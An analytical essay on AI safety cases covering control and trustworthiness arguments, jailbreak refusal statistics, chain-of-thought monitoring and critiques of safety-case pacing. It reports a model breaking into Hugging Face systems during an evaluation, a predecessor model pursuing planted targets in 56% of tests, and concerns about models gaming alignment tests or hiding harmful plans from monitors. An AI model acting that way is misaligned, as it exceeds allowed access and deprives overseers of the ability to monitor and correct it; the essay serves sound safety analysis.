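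Presuming capability has drawbacks too. Claude Opus 4 may never have needed its stricter protections, and such protections sometimes block legitimate work. A company can also say "we can't rule it out" to avoid stating how dangerous it thinks the model is, so reviewers should ask for further testing when it does. OpenAI did that testing for Astra and had an answer 25 days later.

### Evidence about safeguards and conduct

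Once a model has the capability, the risk is P(harm | capable). An inability argument provides no evidence about that probability, so the developer now needs a control argument, a trustworthiness argument, or both.

To make a control argument, the developer has to consider who might try to cause the harm, including the model itself, and then show what would stop them, how often those measures fail, and how quickly staff would notice a failure and respond. The measures may have to be extremely reliable because they have to work on every attempt. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse M's successor during the claim window, and the developer accepts a 0.1% chance that any of them succeeds. Each independent attempt can then have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of success.

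A trustworthiness argument needs evidence about how the model behaves. The developer can give the model opportunities to misbehave, study how training shaped it, and examine its reasoning. Good behaviour while people are obviously watching isn't enough, because the claim also covers situations where the model could get away with causing harm.

OpenAI offered evidence of both kinds for Astra. To test misuse, it used jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into helping with something it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once:

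1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

Refusals alone therefore can't support the argument. OpenAI backs them up with automatic classifiers, stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, and later checks for abuse. Its announcement gave no combined failure rate for these layers, which is the most important figure for a control argument.

To test conduct, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the Hugging Face break-in happened and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The improvement is impressive, but as with M's 60 failed intrusions, a count of zero can't rule out a low rate.

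OpenAI had also trained Astra to respect safety restrictions before testing whether it did. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment tests. Evaluation awareness may distort safety tests more than capability tests, so a developer that replaces an inability argument with a trustworthiness argument may be relying on less dependable tests.

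### Preparing the next argument early

Safeguards have to carry most of the argument well before anyone is sure that the capability is present. If the acceptable probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, the same formula gives the highest acceptable chance of harm from a capable model:

| Probability that the model is capable | Highest acceptable chance of harm if it is |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% |
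| 60% | 0.17% |
| 100% | 0.1% |

If there is a 2% chance that the model has the capability, fairly ordinary safeguards would do. At 10%, the safeguards already have to be five times as reliable, even though many reviewers would still say that the model probably lacks the capability. Going from 60% to certainty raises the required reliability much less. A developer that waits for proof of the capability before building safeguards will therefore have been running an unacceptable risk for some time.

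The time-left formula includes months for this work. Anthropic used that time before Opus 4, but OpenAI had to do much of the work on Astra after its tests raised concerns. OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates its expanded monitoring uses extra computation equal to about 20% of the computation it monitors. Companies under competitive pressure will find these delays and expenses easier to accept if they plan for them.

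Critical capabilities leave even less time, because the safeguards have to be in place during development. OpenAI learned how capable Astra might be by evaluating it, and by then staff were already using it. A developer can avoid this only by setting alert thresholds for earlier, weaker models and tightening security before it trains the next one.

Starting early also lets the developer test its safeguards before a failure could lead to the theft. While M still can't carry out the intrusion, the developer can switch on its monitors, see how many real attempts they miss and how many innocent customers they interrupt, and fix any problems. The results will not fully carry over to a stronger model, which may be better at avoiding detection, but they can reveal ordinary faults, such as alerts that nobody reads.

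### Inability as one premise among several

A model that can cause one kind of harm may be unable to cause another. Anthropic argues, for example, that a model may be able to help with known weapons but not new ones. A developer can therefore concentrate its protections on the harms the model can cause. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, it focused the deployment measures narrowly on certain tasks related to weapons.

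Control arguments can also contain inability claims. OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This works only while the model can't plan a harmful action without showing signs of it in that text. That assumption is an inability claim, so it needs its own tests and expiry condition.

There is already reason to worry about how well people can monitor models' reasoning. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety staff whom OpenAI had just dismissed, published an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They mention that Korbak had been looking for the cause of a drop in how well people could monitor the reasoning of Astra-class models. A drop does not mean that monitoring has stopped working, but it affects one of the safeguards OpenAI cited when it declared Astra ready for release. *OpenAI proposes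 shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company now wants "how well people can monitor a model" to be the first safety check that all developers share. OpenAI has not said what result a model would need to pass.

A mixed safety case should include an inability premise only if that premise strengthens the case. RobotCorp's draft included one with unresolved defeaters, and its authors advised removing the premise.

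### Whether anyone can write the next argument

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star", arguing that each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

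*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), describes the guidelines. The documents have to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing all affected training at once if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw.

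These are sensible rules. The dissent report assigns someone to search for defeaters, and the pause plan works like an expiry condition for a control argument. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the guidelines don't specify how much risk is too much. A dissent report is useful only if its author feels free to write it, and Korbak and colleagues, one of whom had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, say their dismissal has left former coworkers afraid to speak openly.

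In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project on 30 November, Alek Westover (2026) criticizes proposals under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy and halt development if it cannot. He thinks this approach is wrong for now, mainly because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to fall back on unprincipled judgement. Because companies would be pressing them to approve each model, he expects dangerous models to get through with "a stamp of approval".

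He also argues that even a perfect test would not make the idea work. Suppose a test could always show whether deploying a given model would directly cause harm. A company that stopped only when the test predicted harm could still develop dangerous methods that other people could steal. It might also wait too long to stop safely. And other countries would have little reason to trust a promise to stop at some later date.

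OpenAI's guidelines partly address the concern about intervening too late, because they apply to training as well as deployment. They do less to prevent theft, although containment and stronger security should help. They guard against rubber-stamp approval less well than the scheme Westover criticizes, because no outside auditor can stop a training run.

A defender of safety cases has a better reply to Westover's central objection. If nobody can make a compelling case, then reviewers who take the burden of proof seriously will reject every case, and development will stop until someone can. That is close to what Westover wants. He answers that real reviewers under commercial pressure won't behave this way, and the release of Astra gives him some support. OpenAI judged the model's safeguards sufficient under requirements it had developed that summer, and it didn't publish an overall failure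 rate.

Westover also worries that safety cases might halt development for too long, which is hard to reconcile with his fear that they will approve almost anything. Both could happen if the judgements are arbitrary enough. Even then, a scheme that sometimes stops dangerous models is better than no scheme, but the more relevant comparison is with his alternative.

As a stopgap, he proposes laws to slow AI progress, such as banning companies from using any model for AI research for six months after they make it. He would use the time to improve security, work on alignment and develop a science of risk assessment, and would seek an international ban on building more powerful AI until people know how to do it safely. Like an expiry date, a six-month delay requires no measurement of capability, but it holds back harmless models as long as dangerous ones. Ending the international ban would eventually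 require someone to show that a model with dangerous capabilities is safe, so his plan depends on the same missing science as safety cases.

Others agree that this science is missing. Cotra says that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that outsiders can verify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. She supports outside auditing but thinks discussion of it has moved faster than the science. Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that applying safety engineering to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions. Engineers normally begin by drawing a boundary around the system, with the parts they control inside it, and then assess its safety under stated conditions of use. This is difficult with a capable agent because it may cross the boundary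 by itself, as the Hugging Face break-in shows.

Westover is right that the published evidence for models with dangerous capabilities is not yet good enough. Nothing OpenAI announced about Astra comes close to showing a one-in-a-million failure rate, and a developer that can't show something comparable shouldn't claim to have met a 0.1% limit. The documents should still be required, because a written argument gives outsiders specific claims to attack, and a dissent report can expose a weak one before training resumes. But for now, completing the documents should not be enough to restart a run.
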